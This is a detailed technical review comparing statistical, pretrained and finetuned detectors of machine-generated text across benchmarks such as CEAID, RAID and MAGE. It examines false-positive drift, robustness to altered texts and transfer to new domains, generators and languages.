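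Trained classifiers can also fail on short texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set thresholds at a 1% FPR and then cut texts to 50 words. The TPR of RADAR, a pretrained classifier, rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts, so it was mostly reacting to length. Fast-DetectGPT's FPR stayed at 1%. Shill and Nandi also describe Binoculars as stable at all lengths, which is hard to reconcile with Janga and Zhan's results. Different calibration texts may partly explain the disagreement, since Shill and Nandi set their thresholds on documents of mixed length, some as short as 30 words.

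### Comparing detectors at the same realised rate

When thresholds drift by different amounts, a detector can appear to catch more machine text because it flags more of everything. This happens in *NormDetect*, whose detector of the same name cleans the text of unusual characters, then adds a small trained classifier to a Binoculars score. The study set all thresholds at a 0.1% FPR on 3,000 human texts and checked them on 7,521 others from the same eight domains of RAID.

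| Detector and threshold | Human texts flagged | Realised FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, 0.1% target | 21 | 0.28% | 60.3% |
| NormDetect, 0.1% target | 8 | 0.11% | 55.5% |
| NormDetect, loosened to flag 21 | 21 | 0.28% | 61.2% |

At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, Fast-DetectGPT leads by almost five points. At the same realised rate, the difference between the two detectors is 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Fast-DetectGPT's extra false positives may be due to chance, since 3,000 texts are too few to set a 0.1% threshold precisely. However, it wrongly flagged eight of 1,000 poems and none of 1,000 Wikipedia articles.

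Tang and colleagues' data contain a more extreme case. With its threshold set on GEN, Binoculars catches 57% of the machine texts in DetectRL-X, the third-highest TPR of the eight detectors. With a threshold that gives a 5% FPR on DetectRL-X itself, it catches 9% and ranks seventh.

CEAID's method of setting each threshold on the test data is right for ranking detectors because it gives them all the same realised false-positive rate.

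### Human texts that someone has altered

Human writing is often altered before it reaches a detector, for example by a translation program, a writing assistant or the addition of invisible formatting characters. Most robustness tests alter only the machine-generated texts, so they cannot measure how such changes affect the false-positive rate.

Shill and Nandi set each detector's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate on unaltered human documents from RAID and from DetectRL, another English benchmark. On held-out unaltered documents, the rate averaged 1.1% for RAID and 0.9% for DetectRL, so the thresholds held on unaltered text. They then tested the same thresholds on altered versions of 1,440 human documents from each benchmark. The table shows the share that each detector flagged.

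| Detector | Kind | Invisible characters (RAID) | Look-alike letters (RAID) | Machine paraphrase (RAID) | Translated and back (DetectRL) | Polished (DetectRL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | statistical | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Binoculars | statistical | 62% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| Lastde | statistical | 10% | 71% | 1% | 0% | 9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | statistical | 2% | 1% | 20% | 0% | 13% |
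| RADAR | pretrained | 0% | 0% | 3% | 37% | 9% |
| RoBERTa (ChatGPT) | pretrained | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 5% |

Most of the everyday variations tested, such as misspellings, missing articles and British spelling, left every detector's false-positive rate at 2% or less. The large increases came from changes that disturb how a language model splits text into tokens, or that replace the writer's wording with a machine's.

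The choice of language model matters as much as the formula. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the RAID documents with invisible characters when it ran on GPT-Neo, and 99.9% when it ran on its two default Falcon models. The Falcon version was the better detector on unaltered text.

Some of these false positives are easy to prevent by cleaning the text first. After Shill and Nandi stripped out the invisible characters, log-likelihood's false-positive rate fell from 98% back to 1%. *NormDetect* reports a similar test on 1,000 human-written documents. Its detector, which cleans every text first, flagged at most one document after each of ten changes that preserve the writer's wording.

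Cleaning the text can't undo a paraphrase. People could also disagree about whether flagging a paraphrased or polished document is an error, since a machine chose many of the words. A school that allows writing assistants would count it as an error, but a school that bans them might not.

### CEAID's test on altered texts

Macko and Kopal also tested all ten of their detectors on altered text. For this they used the smaller sample of 1,400 human and 1,400 machine texts, and the finetuned variants trained on German, Hungarian and Polish. In one version, a language model newer than CEAID's generators paraphrased the texts. In the other, a program replaced letters with similar-looking ones.

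| Detector | Kind | TPR, original | TPR, paraphrased | TPR, look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | finetuned | 88% | 95% | 64% |
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | finetuned | 85% | 91% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-2B | finetuned | 82% | 90% | 54% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | finetuned | 75% | 81% | 8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | statistical | 44% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Binoculars | statistical | 43% | 26% | 0.4% |
| LLM-Deviation | statistical | 21% | 9% | 0.4% |
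| BLOOMZ-3B-mixed | pretrained | 17% | 50% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-detector-RoBERTa-Chinese | pretrained | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| Longformer | pretrained | 7% | 5% | 2% |

Finetuned detectors have an average TPR of 89% on paraphrased text, compared with 24% for pretrained detectors and 20% for statistical ones. When letters are replaced with look-alikes, the averages are 36%, 5% and 0.3%. Macko and Kopal conclude that finetuned detectors are the most robust. This is true on average, but the finetuned XLM-RoBERTa does slightly worse than one of the pretrained detectors on text with look-alike letters.

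What these figures mean for false positives depends on whether Macko and Kopal altered the human texts too. Their description of the method is ambiguous, but an appendix mentions altering machine-generated texts and not human ones. The results make it almost certain that they altered only the machine texts. With look-alike letters, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.08, so it almost always ranks a machine text below a human one. If they had altered both, the scores of both would have moved together. When Shill and Nandi put look-alike letters into human and machine texts from RAID, their nine detectors had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.68.

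Macko and Kopal also don't say whether they set new thresholds for the altered texts. If the human texts stayed the same, a new search would give the same threshold, because a threshold at a 5% false-positive rate depends only on the human texts' scores.

The 5% in this test therefore refers only to unaltered human texts. The results show how well altered machine text escapes detection, but not how many altered human texts the detectors would flag. All four finetuned detectors catch 6 to 8 percentage points more machine text after paraphrasing, and the BLOOMZ detector catches three times as much. Macko and Kopal suggest that paraphrasing makes texts longer and so easier to detect. The detectors may also be recognising the style of machine paraphrase, especially the finetuned ones, whose machine-written training posts had all been paraphrased three times. If so, they might also flag an essay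 that a Slovak student wrote and then tidied up with a language model. Running the 1,400 human texts through the same paraphraser would show how many the detectors flag after paraphrasing.

### Whether drift favours one kind of detector

No kind of detector has a clear advantage in these experiments. Statistical detectors have the worst record on new datasets, but Tang and colleagues tested only statistical detectors, as did Janga and Zhan. RADAR was trained on labelled examples, yet its false-positive rate was 61% on short texts and 37% on back-translated ones, so such training does not prevent drift.

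There is little evidence on finetuned detectors. *NormDetect* tests one, a DeBERTa model trained on 5,692 texts from RAID. At the 0.1% target, it flagged 7 of the 7,521 human texts (0.09%) and caught 83% of machine texts, more than any other detector in the study. It failed the study's safety rule, which requires 95% confidence that the FPR is no higher than 1% in every domain, because it flagged two of only 521 human-written reviews. Two out of 1,000 would have passed. All the human texts came from the same eight domains as the detector's training data, so the result is good evidence that a finetuned detector's threshold can hold on familiar kinds of text, but little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

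CEAID's 49-point gap between the best finetuned detector and the best statistical detector was measured with both at the same actual false-positive rate. If the thresholds had been fixed in advance, the gap could have been larger or smaller, depending on which detector's scores for human-written text shifted more on new text.

A benchmark can show whether a 5% threshold holds on new text by reporting both the target and actual false-positive rates for each group of texts. Shill and Nandi recommend reporting results by text length and including the false-positive rate on altered human texts. For CEAID, Macko and Kopal could set each detector's threshold on human texts from the training split that it had not trained on, then count false positives in the test set. The 250 human texts for each language and domain would be too few to distinguish 5% from 6%, but enough to detect a rate of 10% or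 30%.

It would be useful to report two TPRs for each detector. The TPR at the frozen threshold, reported with the realised FPR, shows the performance a user would get. The TPR at a matched FPR allows a fair ranking. Slovak and Slovenian posts would be the most informative group because the training split contains none, so every threshold applied to them would have to come from other languages or from news.

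## Experiments that test finetuned detectors away from their training data

Macko and Kopal trained and tested CEAID's finetuned detectors on the same collections of news and posts, with the same generators. Schools and platforms can seldom do that. A finetuned detector applied to text from elsewhere counts as a pretrained one, so the lead of finetuned over pretrained detectors is partly a matter of definition. But experiments can measure how much performance a detector loses when the source, generator or language changes, and whether it still beats a statistical detector.

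### A different source of text

*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finetuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on four English-language benchmarks. IntelLabs contains peer reviews of machine-learning papers, FAID contains theses and abstracts, and MAGE and MIRAGE mix several kinds of text. The plain classifier did very well on text similar to its training data. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it caught practically every IntelLabs review by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, while Anchor, a detector designed for IntelLabs, caught 64% and 60%.

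They then tested each detector on the other benchmarks. These are the TPRs at a 1% FPR, with OpenAI's pretrained 2019 detector for comparison.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| OpenAI's 2019 data | 11.3% | 19.7% | 1.1% | 2.9% |

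The four finetuned detectors catch an average of 88% of machine texts on their own benchmarks and 31% on the others. Their AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.78, about the same as Fast-DetectGPT's on CEAID, though CEAID's texts are quite different. A detector can also have a high AUC and still miss nearly all machine texts. The one trained on MIRAGE has an AUC of 0.92 on FAID but catches only 4% of the machine texts there.

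A larger training set did not prevent these losses. The MAGE detector was trained on a corpus of 437,000 texts, and the MIRAGE detector was trained on 1,000. Both use the same size of RoBERTa, but the MIRAGE detector did better on IntelLabs and FAID, which neither was trained on.

The MAGE detector did well in one transfer test, catching 90% of ChatGPT's answers in HC3, a question-answering dataset from 2023, at a 1% FPR. But HC3 is easy for other kinds of detector too. On a test set that extends HC3's questions and answers, Stowe and Patil measured AUCs of 0.99 for Binoculars and 1.00 for Fast-DetectGPT.

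Stowe and Patil found a smaller loss from changing the source. They trained models on 10,000 texts from each of four English collections (MAGE, RAID, M4GT-Bench and the extended HC3) and tested them on seven test sets drawn from those collections. Models trained on matching data scored an AUC 0.06 higher on average than the best model trained on another collection. This understates the usual loss, because nobody can know in advance which outside model will be best.

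Detectors finetuned on matching data did best on five of the seven test sets. The exceptions were MAGE's out-of-domain texts and a paraphrased version of them, where detectors finetuned on other collections did much better than the one finetuned on MAGE. Stowe and Patil count MAGE training as a match for these two sets, but only the other five had a real match. The texts in these two come from four datasets absent from MAGE's training split, and GPT-4 wrote the machine texts.

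The closest test of CEAID's own detectors comes from the same research group. In *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Macko, Moro and Srba (2025) finetuned mDeBERTa on MULTITuDE_v3 and MultiSocial, the two collections from which CEAID is built. They tested it on both collections and on two outside datasets: SemEval, the multilingual test set of a 2024 detection contest, and MIX, which combines existing datasets in seven languages with text from over 75 generators.

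| Test set | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MULTITuDE_v3 (news) | 0.994 | 98.8% |
| MultiSocial (posts) | 0.975 | 88.6% |
| SemEval | 0.831 | 0% |
| MIX | 0.550 | 0% |

The detector is barely better than chance on MIX. It was trained on far more data than the 3,944 texts used to train each CEAID variant, so there is little reason to expect CEAID's mDeBERTa to do better on MIX.

### Human texts with near-certain machine scores

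As with CEAID's zeros for Slovenian, the two zeros mean that no threshold on the detector's output brings the FPR down to 5%. Even at a threshold of 0.999, the detector flagged 38% of the human texts in SemEval and 40% of those in MIX. Macko and colleagues trained their smaller models in half precision, a 16-bit number format, so rounding may have contributed to the tied scores. The underlying problem is that the classifier gives scores close to 1 to many human texts unlike those in its training data.

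Shen and colleagues found the same problem when they changed only the kind of text and kept the same pool of generators. They trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every domain. The resulting detectors assigned a machine probability of at least 0.95 to 60% of 5,000 human texts from the held-out domains.

The scores were still informative, because most machine texts scored even closer to 1. When the threshold was reset to give a 1% FPR on each held-out domain, the detectors caught 59% of machine texts on average, ranging from 27% on BBC news to 87% on posts from a Reddit debating forum. Recalibrating on human texts from the new domain would therefore restore much of the usefulness of a detector that is unusable at its old threshold.

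Stowe and Patil tested for false positives on three collections of only human writing: 1,630 short stories, 5,000 essays by students aged 11 to 17, and the posts of 5,000 Twitter users. Every detector's threshold was 0.5. The last column gives the share of machine texts each detector caught across the seven benchmark test sets combined.

| Detector | Kind | Stories flagged | Essays flagged | Twitter users flagged | Machine texts caught |
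|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | statistical | 10% | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (Falcon) | statistical | 25% | 17% | 4% | 63% |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | pretrained | 42% | 12% | 68% | 83% |
| RADAR | pretrained | 82% | 32% | 100% | 66% |
| RoBERTa (extended HC3) | finetuned | 47% | 31% | 0% | 83% |
| RoBERTa (M4GT) | finetuned | 26% | 7% | 50% | 82% |
| RoBERTa (MAGE) | finetuned | 63% | 46% | 97% | 91% |
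| RoBERTa (RAID) | finetuned | 68% | 96% | 85% | 91% |

None of the 27 systems tested correctly identified more than 80% of the human texts and more than 80% of the machine texts. Statistical detectors missed machine text, while finetuned detectors flagged human text as machine-generated.

Imbalanced training data may also have contributed to those accusations. RAID's training split is 97% machine-written and MAGE's is 71%. Stowe and Patil sampled their training texts at random, so the RAID model was probably trained on only about 300 human texts out of 10,000. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier trained on such a mixture is biased towards labelling any text as machine-written. Thresholds set for a 5% FPR would have removed that bias from the comparison.

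### A different generator or language

FAID separates the effect of a new generator from that of a new source. Its detectors sort texts into human, machine and mixed. Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa did so with these accuracies:

| Test texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar domains and generators | 94% |
| New generators (Qwen, Mistral, Gemma) | 93% |
| New domain (English-exam essays) | 73% |
| New domain and new generators | 68% |

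Performance fell by one percentage point on new generators and by 21 points on a new domain. MIRAGE's results at a 5% FPR also suggest that finetuned detectors still work on new generators. RoBERTa-large was trained on 500 human passages and GPT-3.5's polished versions of them, then tested on passages that 17 generators had polished, written or rewritten. It caught 86% of the machine texts, while OpenAI's two pretrained detectors from 2019 caught 7% and 8%.

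David measured much larger losses between generations of models from the same company. The experiments covered four OpenAI and four Anthropic models, with human texts from the same sources throughout. Each RoBERTa detector was trained on a single generator. At a 1% FPR, averaged over ten seeds, the detectors caught 85% to 98% of texts by the generator they were trained on and about 70% of texts by the same company's other models.

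The losses grew with the distance between generations. A detector trained on GPT-3.5 caught 92% of GPT-4o's texts, 57% of GPT-4.1's and 22% of o4-mini's. David concludes that detectors trained on newer models transfer better to older ones than the reverse. That holds for the two ends of the OpenAI series, where the detector trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5's texts, compared with 22% in the other direction. It doesn't hold for Anthropic's models, where the detector trained on Claude 3 Opus caught 58% of Claude 4 Sonnet's texts, compared with 48% in the other direction.

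The breadth of the training data probably explains much of the difference between these results. FAID's training texts come from four families of generators, while David's come from one model at a time. The results also use different measures, and a modest shift in scores can lower the TPR at a 1% FPR more than it lowers accuracy. CEAID's detectors were trained on text from several generators, so their performance might drop only slightly on a new generator of similar age, but none of their training text is by a model newer than early 2024.

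Finetuned detectors lose less performance when the language changes than when the source changes. The mDeBERTa detector that failed on MIX had an AUC of 0.94 on Slovenian posts in MultiSocial, 0.92 on Irish and 0.87 on Scottish Gaelic, although these languages had too few posts for training. In CEAID, a Llama model finetuned only on Polish also did well in most of the other languages. In both cases, the platforms and generators were the same as in training.

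### What more training data can restore

Training on several benchmarks did not reliably improve detection on a new one. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three benchmarks at a time and tested them on the fourth. The best of these detectors had a higher AUC than the best detector trained on one benchmark when tested on MIRAGE (0.87 vs. 0.83), about the same AUC on IntelLabs, and a lower AUC on FAID (0.83 vs. 0.92) and MAGE (0.61 vs. 0.73).

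Macko and colleagues had more success with a broader mixture. They added human texts in many more languages, along with machine texts disguised by paraphrasing, by translation into another language and back, and by an adversarial attack. The full mixture had almost a million texts. The table gives TPRs at a 5% FPR.

| Detector | Training | MultiSocial | SemEval | MIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa-v3-base | original | 89% | 0% | 0% |
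| mDeBERTa-v3-base | broader | 78% | 68% | 5% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | broader | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | broader | 78% | 83% | 31% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | broader | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | broader | 84% | 83% | 52% |

Broader training lowered mDeBERTa's score by 11 points on familiar posts and raised it by 68 on SemEval. Gemma did best on both outside datasets, but it is the largest model, and Macko and colleagues did not train it on the original mixture, so its result does not separate the effect of the model from that of the data. They also used performance on 2,000 texts from MIX to decide when to stop training, which makes MIX a weaker test of performance on unfamiliar data than SemEval.

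A few labelled texts from the new source also help. Shen and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on many small tasks so that it could adapt quickly, then gave it ten human and ten machine texts from each held-out MAGE domain. The average TPR at a 1% FPR rose from 59% to 63%, and to 69% when they combined the adapted detector with the original. They chose the best of several ways to combine the two after seeing the results, so the 69% may be slightly high.

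On FAID, further finetuning on a validation set from the new domain raised accuracy from 73% to 92%, close to the 94% on familiar text. Much of a finetuned detector's advantage thus depends on labelled text from the domain where it will be used.

### Statistical detectors on newer generators

A statistical detector has no training source to leave behind, but it depends on how well its scoring model anticipates the generator. David ran Binoculars on the same texts as the finetuned detectors, with these TPRs at a 1% FPR:

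| Type of text | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| News | 41% | 1% | 9% | 11% |
| Creative | 99% | 40% | 27% | 30% |

On academic texts by Anthropic's models, the true-positive rate fell from 49% for Claude 3 Opus to 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. On creative writing it fell only from 94% to 81%.

David concludes that statistical detection fails on newer models. It does fail on formal text at a 1% FPR, but the AUCs for the three newer OpenAI models range from 0.80 to 0.98 and average 0.92, well above the 0.77 that Binoculars reached in CEAID. Most machine texts still score higher than most human ones, but a few human texts score so high that the threshold needed for a 1% FPR misses many machine texts. The TPR at a 5% FPR could be much higher, but David does not report it.

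Some of the thresholds are also based on very few texts. The GPT-4.1 data include about 330 human texts per domain, so a 1% FPR allows at most three false positives. The GPT-4o data include about 2,000 per domain, so the collapse on that model is more certain.

In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, Chen and Khisti (2026) tested detectors on an even newer generator, GPT-5-Chat, which continued news articles, stories and Wikipedia passages from their first 30 tokens. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.43 and Binoculars 0.50. Under the bell-curve model, an AUC of 0.43 would imply a TPR of about 3% at a 5% FPR, which is worse than the 5% expected from guessing. The default scoring model was GPT-2 Large, from 2019, and Chen and Khisti found that most of the detectors improve with a stronger one. The low AUCs therefore reflect the use of an old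 scoring model on new text as much as the detectors' formulas.

The generator's age is not the whole explanation, because Fast-DetectGPT's results also varied widely among three generators from 2023. On DetectRL, its TPR at a 5% FPR was 55% for Llama-2-70B, 43% for GPT-3.5 and under 5% for Claude-instant. The AUC for Claude-instant was 0.37, and its texts were less predictable to the scoring model than human texts were.

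Chen and Khisti's own detector, SurpMark, uses the order in which predictable and surprising tokens occur. It sorts each token's improbability into one of six or seven levels and counts how often each level follows each other level, which gives a small table of transition probabilities. Language models tend to return to a very predictable token straight after a surprising one. SurpMark compares the table T for a new text with a table P from known machine texts and a table Q from known human texts:

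score = GJS(P, T) − GJS(Q, T)

GJS(A, B) = [α D(A‖C) + D(B‖C)] / (1 + α), with C = (αA + B) / (1 + α)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and α is the length of the reference texts divided by the length of the new text. A low score means the text is closer to the machine reference. On GPT-5-Chat, SurpMark had an AUC of about 0.8.

SurpMark combines word probabilities with labelled references, which gives it some of the help that CEAID gave only to finetuned detectors. The references still help when the source changes. Chen and Khisti tested SurpMark on three kinds of text in DetectRL, with references from the same kind of text or from another.

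| Detector | Average AUC | Average TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.71 | 48% |
| SurpMark, references of the same kind | 0.86 | 56% |
| SurpMark, references of another kind | 0.84 | 59% |

Each test set has only 150 human texts, so the three-point rise in TPR means little, but there is no sign of the steep losses seen with finetuned RoBERTa. A table of about 40 numbers can hold little detail specific to one source. The references and the test used the same generators, so this experiment doesn't measure performance on new ones.

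Whether statistical or pretrained detectors rank higher depends on the measure. Stowe and Patil ranked 15 public detectors by eight measures. The statistical detector Fast-DetectGPT, run with Falcon, had the best average rank on AUC (2.1) and on TPR at a 1% FPR (2.7). The pretrained detector DeTeCtive, trained on MAGE, had the best average rank on F1 at a threshold of 0.5 (3.9), but its average rank on AUC was 10.

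Each detector's average rank varied across the measures, with a variance from 0.77 to 15.25, or a standard deviation of about one to four places. A version of the trained detector BiScope varied the most. It flagged very little text, so it ranked near the top on precision and last on recall.

### Generators finetuned on human posts

People who want machine text to pass as human can also train the generator. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) finetuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models on up to 2,000 real tweets, for no more than $26 per model. They then had the original and finetuned models write tweets on 11 controversial topics.

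The table averages detection accuracy over the four generators. Humans wrote half of the test tweets, so guessing would score 50%. The finetuned RoBERTa was trained on tweets from the same generator and prompt as the test tweets. Binoculars had its threshold calibrated on similar tweets, and the pretrained ChatGPT detector ran unchanged.

| How the tweets were made | RoBERTa (finetuned) | Binoculars | ChatGPT detector (pretrained) |
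|---|---|---|---|
| One paraphrase of a human tweet | 92% | 59% | 56% |
| Three successive paraphrases | 96% | 58% | 57% |
| Written from a topic and stance | 99% | 73% | 56% |
| The same, by a generator finetuned on 2,000 tweets | 77% | 55% | 51% |

Paraphrasing text three times, as was done with CEAID's machine posts, raised RoBERTa's accuracy by four points over a single paraphrase and didn't change Binoculars' accuracy. The repeated paraphrasing may therefore have slightly widened the gap on CEAID, but it can't be the main reason for it, because RoBERTa did even better on tweets written from a topic.

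Finetuning the generator hurt every detector. RoBERTa's accuracy on GPT-4o text dropped from 99.9% to 72%. For 72% accuracy, the bell-curve model gives an AUC of 0.79 and a TPR of 31% at a 5% FPR, the same values it gives for Fast-DetectGPT on CEAID. Human judges were 54% accurate, no better than the weaker detectors.

Those results apply only when the defender has labelled tweets from the exact generator in use. RoBERTa's accuracy on the finetuned GPT-4o's tweets was 50.5% when it was trained on tweets from the ordinary GPT-4o, and 67% when it was trained on tweets from a finetuned Llama-3-8B. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection is not feasible without the exact generator. Their figures support a weaker conclusion for finetuned detectors, which kept most of their small advantage over chance when trained on tweets from a different finetuned generator. Fast-DetectGPT performed near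 chance on the same tweets, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.53 for every scoring model they tried, including models finetuned on the same human tweets.

### Where the finetuned lead survives

David's results allow a direct comparison between Binoculars and finetuned detectors that were not trained on the generator's text. The Binoculars figures below are averages over the types of text, and all TPRs are at a 1% FPR.

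| Generator | Detector trained on it | Detectors trained on its three siblings | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 56% to 89% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% to 92% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 57% to 96% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 22% to 75% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85% | 43% to 58% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 69% to 87% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 55% to 92% | 34% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 58% to 88% | 44% |

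Even the worst sibling-trained detector beats Binoculars on six of the eight generators. The exceptions are the oldest model from each company. Finetuned detectors therefore usually still outperform statistical ones on a new generator, provided that the human texts come from the same sources and the generator is not too different from the one used in training. The same is probably true for a new language under the same conditions, although most of that evidence comes from one research group.

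Finetuned detectors do not reliably keep their lead on text from sources they weren't trained on. Stowe and Patil, who come closest to testing this directly, report that models trained on other collections beat the best public detector on only two of their seven test sets. The ranking of statistical and pretrained detectors is even less stable, because it changes with the generator, the scoring model and the measure.

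Neither Shen and colleagues nor Macko and colleagues ran statistical detectors on the sources their finetuned detectors hadn't been trained on, so nobody knows whether Fast-DetectGPT would have beaten them. The mDeBERTa detector trained on CEAID's own sources caught no AI-generated text in SemEval or MIX. Running Fast-DetectGPT with mGPT on both datasets at a 5% FPR would show whether it does better.

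## Shared benchmarks and contests run by other teams

Macko and Kopal chose CEAID's texts, trained its finetuned detectors and ran all the others, so it matters whether other teams get similar results. Contests provide one check, because the organisers score detectors that other people built. Several researchers have also repeated all or part of the three-way comparison on their own texts.

### RAID before and after teams could train on it

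In 2024, Dugan and colleagues tested 12 detectors on RAID's English texts, which come from 11 generators and eight domains. They trained none of the detectors on RAID and set a separate threshold for each detector in each domain to give a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Label in RAID | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | commercial | 85.0% |
| Binoculars | metric-based | 79.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | metric-based | 73.6% |
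| Winston | commercial | 71.0% |
| RADAR | neural | 70.9% |
| GPTZero | commercial | 66.5% |
| ZeroGPT | commercial | 65.5% (missed the 5% target) |
| GLTR | metric-based | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa-base (GPT-2) | neural | 59.1% |
| RoBERTa-large (GPT-2) | neural | 56.7% |
| RoBERTa-base (ChatGPT) | neural | 44.8% |
| LLMDet | metric-based | 35.0% |

Binoculars, the best statistical detector, leads RADAR, the best pretrained one, by 9 points. The corresponding lead in CEAID is about 25 points.

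The pretrained detectors do best on text like their training data. RoBERTa-large, which OpenAI trained on GPT-2's output, catches 96% of GPT-2's texts but only 34% of GPT-4's. RADAR catches 88% of machine-written news articles and 14% of machine-written film reviews. Binoculars' detection rate varies much less between domains, from 77% to 84%.

The statistical detectors have a different weakness. Some users run a generator with a repetition penalty, which makes it less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. The generator then picks words that a scoring model finds improbable. Dugan and colleagues report results by group of generators, and weighting the groups by size gives these TPRs:

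| Detector | Kind | No repetition penalty | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | statistical | 94% | 53% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | statistical | 90% | 43% |
| RADAR | pretrained | 77% | 60% |

About a third of RAID's machine texts were generated with a repetition penalty, and these make up four-fifths of the texts that Binoculars misses. Only the open generators offer this setting, but Binoculars catches 93% of the texts they generate without it, so the choice of generators doesn't explain the misses. Whether statistical or pretrained detectors rank first on RAID therefore depends on the repetition penalty, which most comparisons don't mention.

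Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) then ran a contest on RAID, described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*. Nine teams could train on about 13,000 human and 455,000 machine texts. The organisers withheld the labels of the test texts, which were new documents from the same domains and generators.

| Entry | Training | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Leidos (DistilRoBERTa) | RAID | 99.4% |
| Pangram | its own data, then RAID | 99.3% |
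| USTC-BUPT (RoBERTa-large) | RAID | 98.1% |
| LuxVeri (two RoBERTa models) | RAID | 82.6% |
| Binoculars (baseline) | none | 79.0% |
| MOSAIC (statistical) | none | 75.2% |
| RADAR (baseline) | other data | 65.6% |
| 1-800-SHARED-TASKS | other data | 57.1% |
| RoBERTa-large (baseline) | GPT-2 texts | 55.7% |

The organisers reran four of the 2024 detectors as baselines, and all four scored slightly lower than before, so the test had not become easier. The highest TPR still rose from 85% to 99%. Six of the nine teams beat Binoculars, but neither of the two teams that did not use RAID's training data did.

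The clearest comparison is between the two RoBERTa-large detectors. The one trained on GPT-2's texts caught 56% of machine texts, while USTC-BUPT's, trained on RAID, caught 98%. Training on the benchmark's own data probably accounts for most of the difference, though USTC-BUPT also emphasized difficult examples during training.

Training on similar texts also removed the weakness that repetition penalties expose. Leidos caught 99.4% of the machine texts overall, and a third of those texts were generated with a penalty, so it must have caught at least 98% of that third. Its training data contained many such examples. A user checking texts generated with a setting absent from the training data would not have this advantage.

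The teams' detectors may have learned partly from formatting. Dugan and colleagues found that all of the machine-written recipes and none of the human ones had numbered steps, and that only the human abstracts had line breaks. After they removed the worst of these differences, the score of a RoBERTa-base detector trained on RAID fell from 92.7 to 89.7. The drop was small, but they had not finished looking for other differences. USTC-BUPT's second entry, a RoBERTa-base model, caught 99% of machine-written recipes and 83% of abstracts but at most 41% in any other domain. We would expect these results from a detector that had learned mainly formatting, but nobody has checked whether this one did.

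Finetuned models also won both subtasks of the 2025 contest at PAN, a long-running series of shared tasks on authorship. The winning entry, described in Macko's *mdok of KInIT* (2025), used small language models finetuned to tell human from machine text and to sort different kinds of human–AI collaboration. The organisers' *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes the 2025 contest as testing detectors on text disguised in ways the entrants didn't know in advance. Macko is also CEAID's first author, but other people supplied the PAN test.

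### The three kinds compared in Kazakh

Ozaman's October 2026 study of Kazakh is the closest independent repeat of CEAID's design. It uses 3,811 human passages from encyclopedic, news, web and educational pages, all from before ChatGPT's release. It also uses 5,597 passages that nine generators wrote, continued, edited or translated. Ozaman trained the finetuned detectors on text by four of the generators and kept four others for testing.

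Ozaman set each threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on human texts outside the test set, then measured the actual false-positive rate on 1,530 test passages. The true-positive rates are for text from the four generators used in training.

| Detector | Kind | AUC | Realised FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | finetuned | 0.998 | 0.8% | 98.8% |
| Binoculars (Gemma-4-E2B) | statistical | 0.931 | 0.8% | 50.3% |
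| Fast-DetectGPT (Llama-3.2-3B) | statistical | 0.814 | 1.0% | 16.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (mGPT) | statistical | 0.808 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (mGPT adapted to Kazakh) | statistical | 0.849 | 0.6% | 9.8% |
| Five public detectors | pretrained | 0.29 to 0.65 | 1.6% to 2.5% for four of them | at most 1.3% |

The ranking is the same as in CEAID. The pretrained detectors, all trained on English, are useless here at a 1% FPR, and at their default threshold of 0.5 they do more harm than good. One flagged 81% of human passages and 52% of machine ones. Fakespot's flagged 25.5% of human passages. If 5% of submissions were machine-written, 93% of those it flagged would be human-written.

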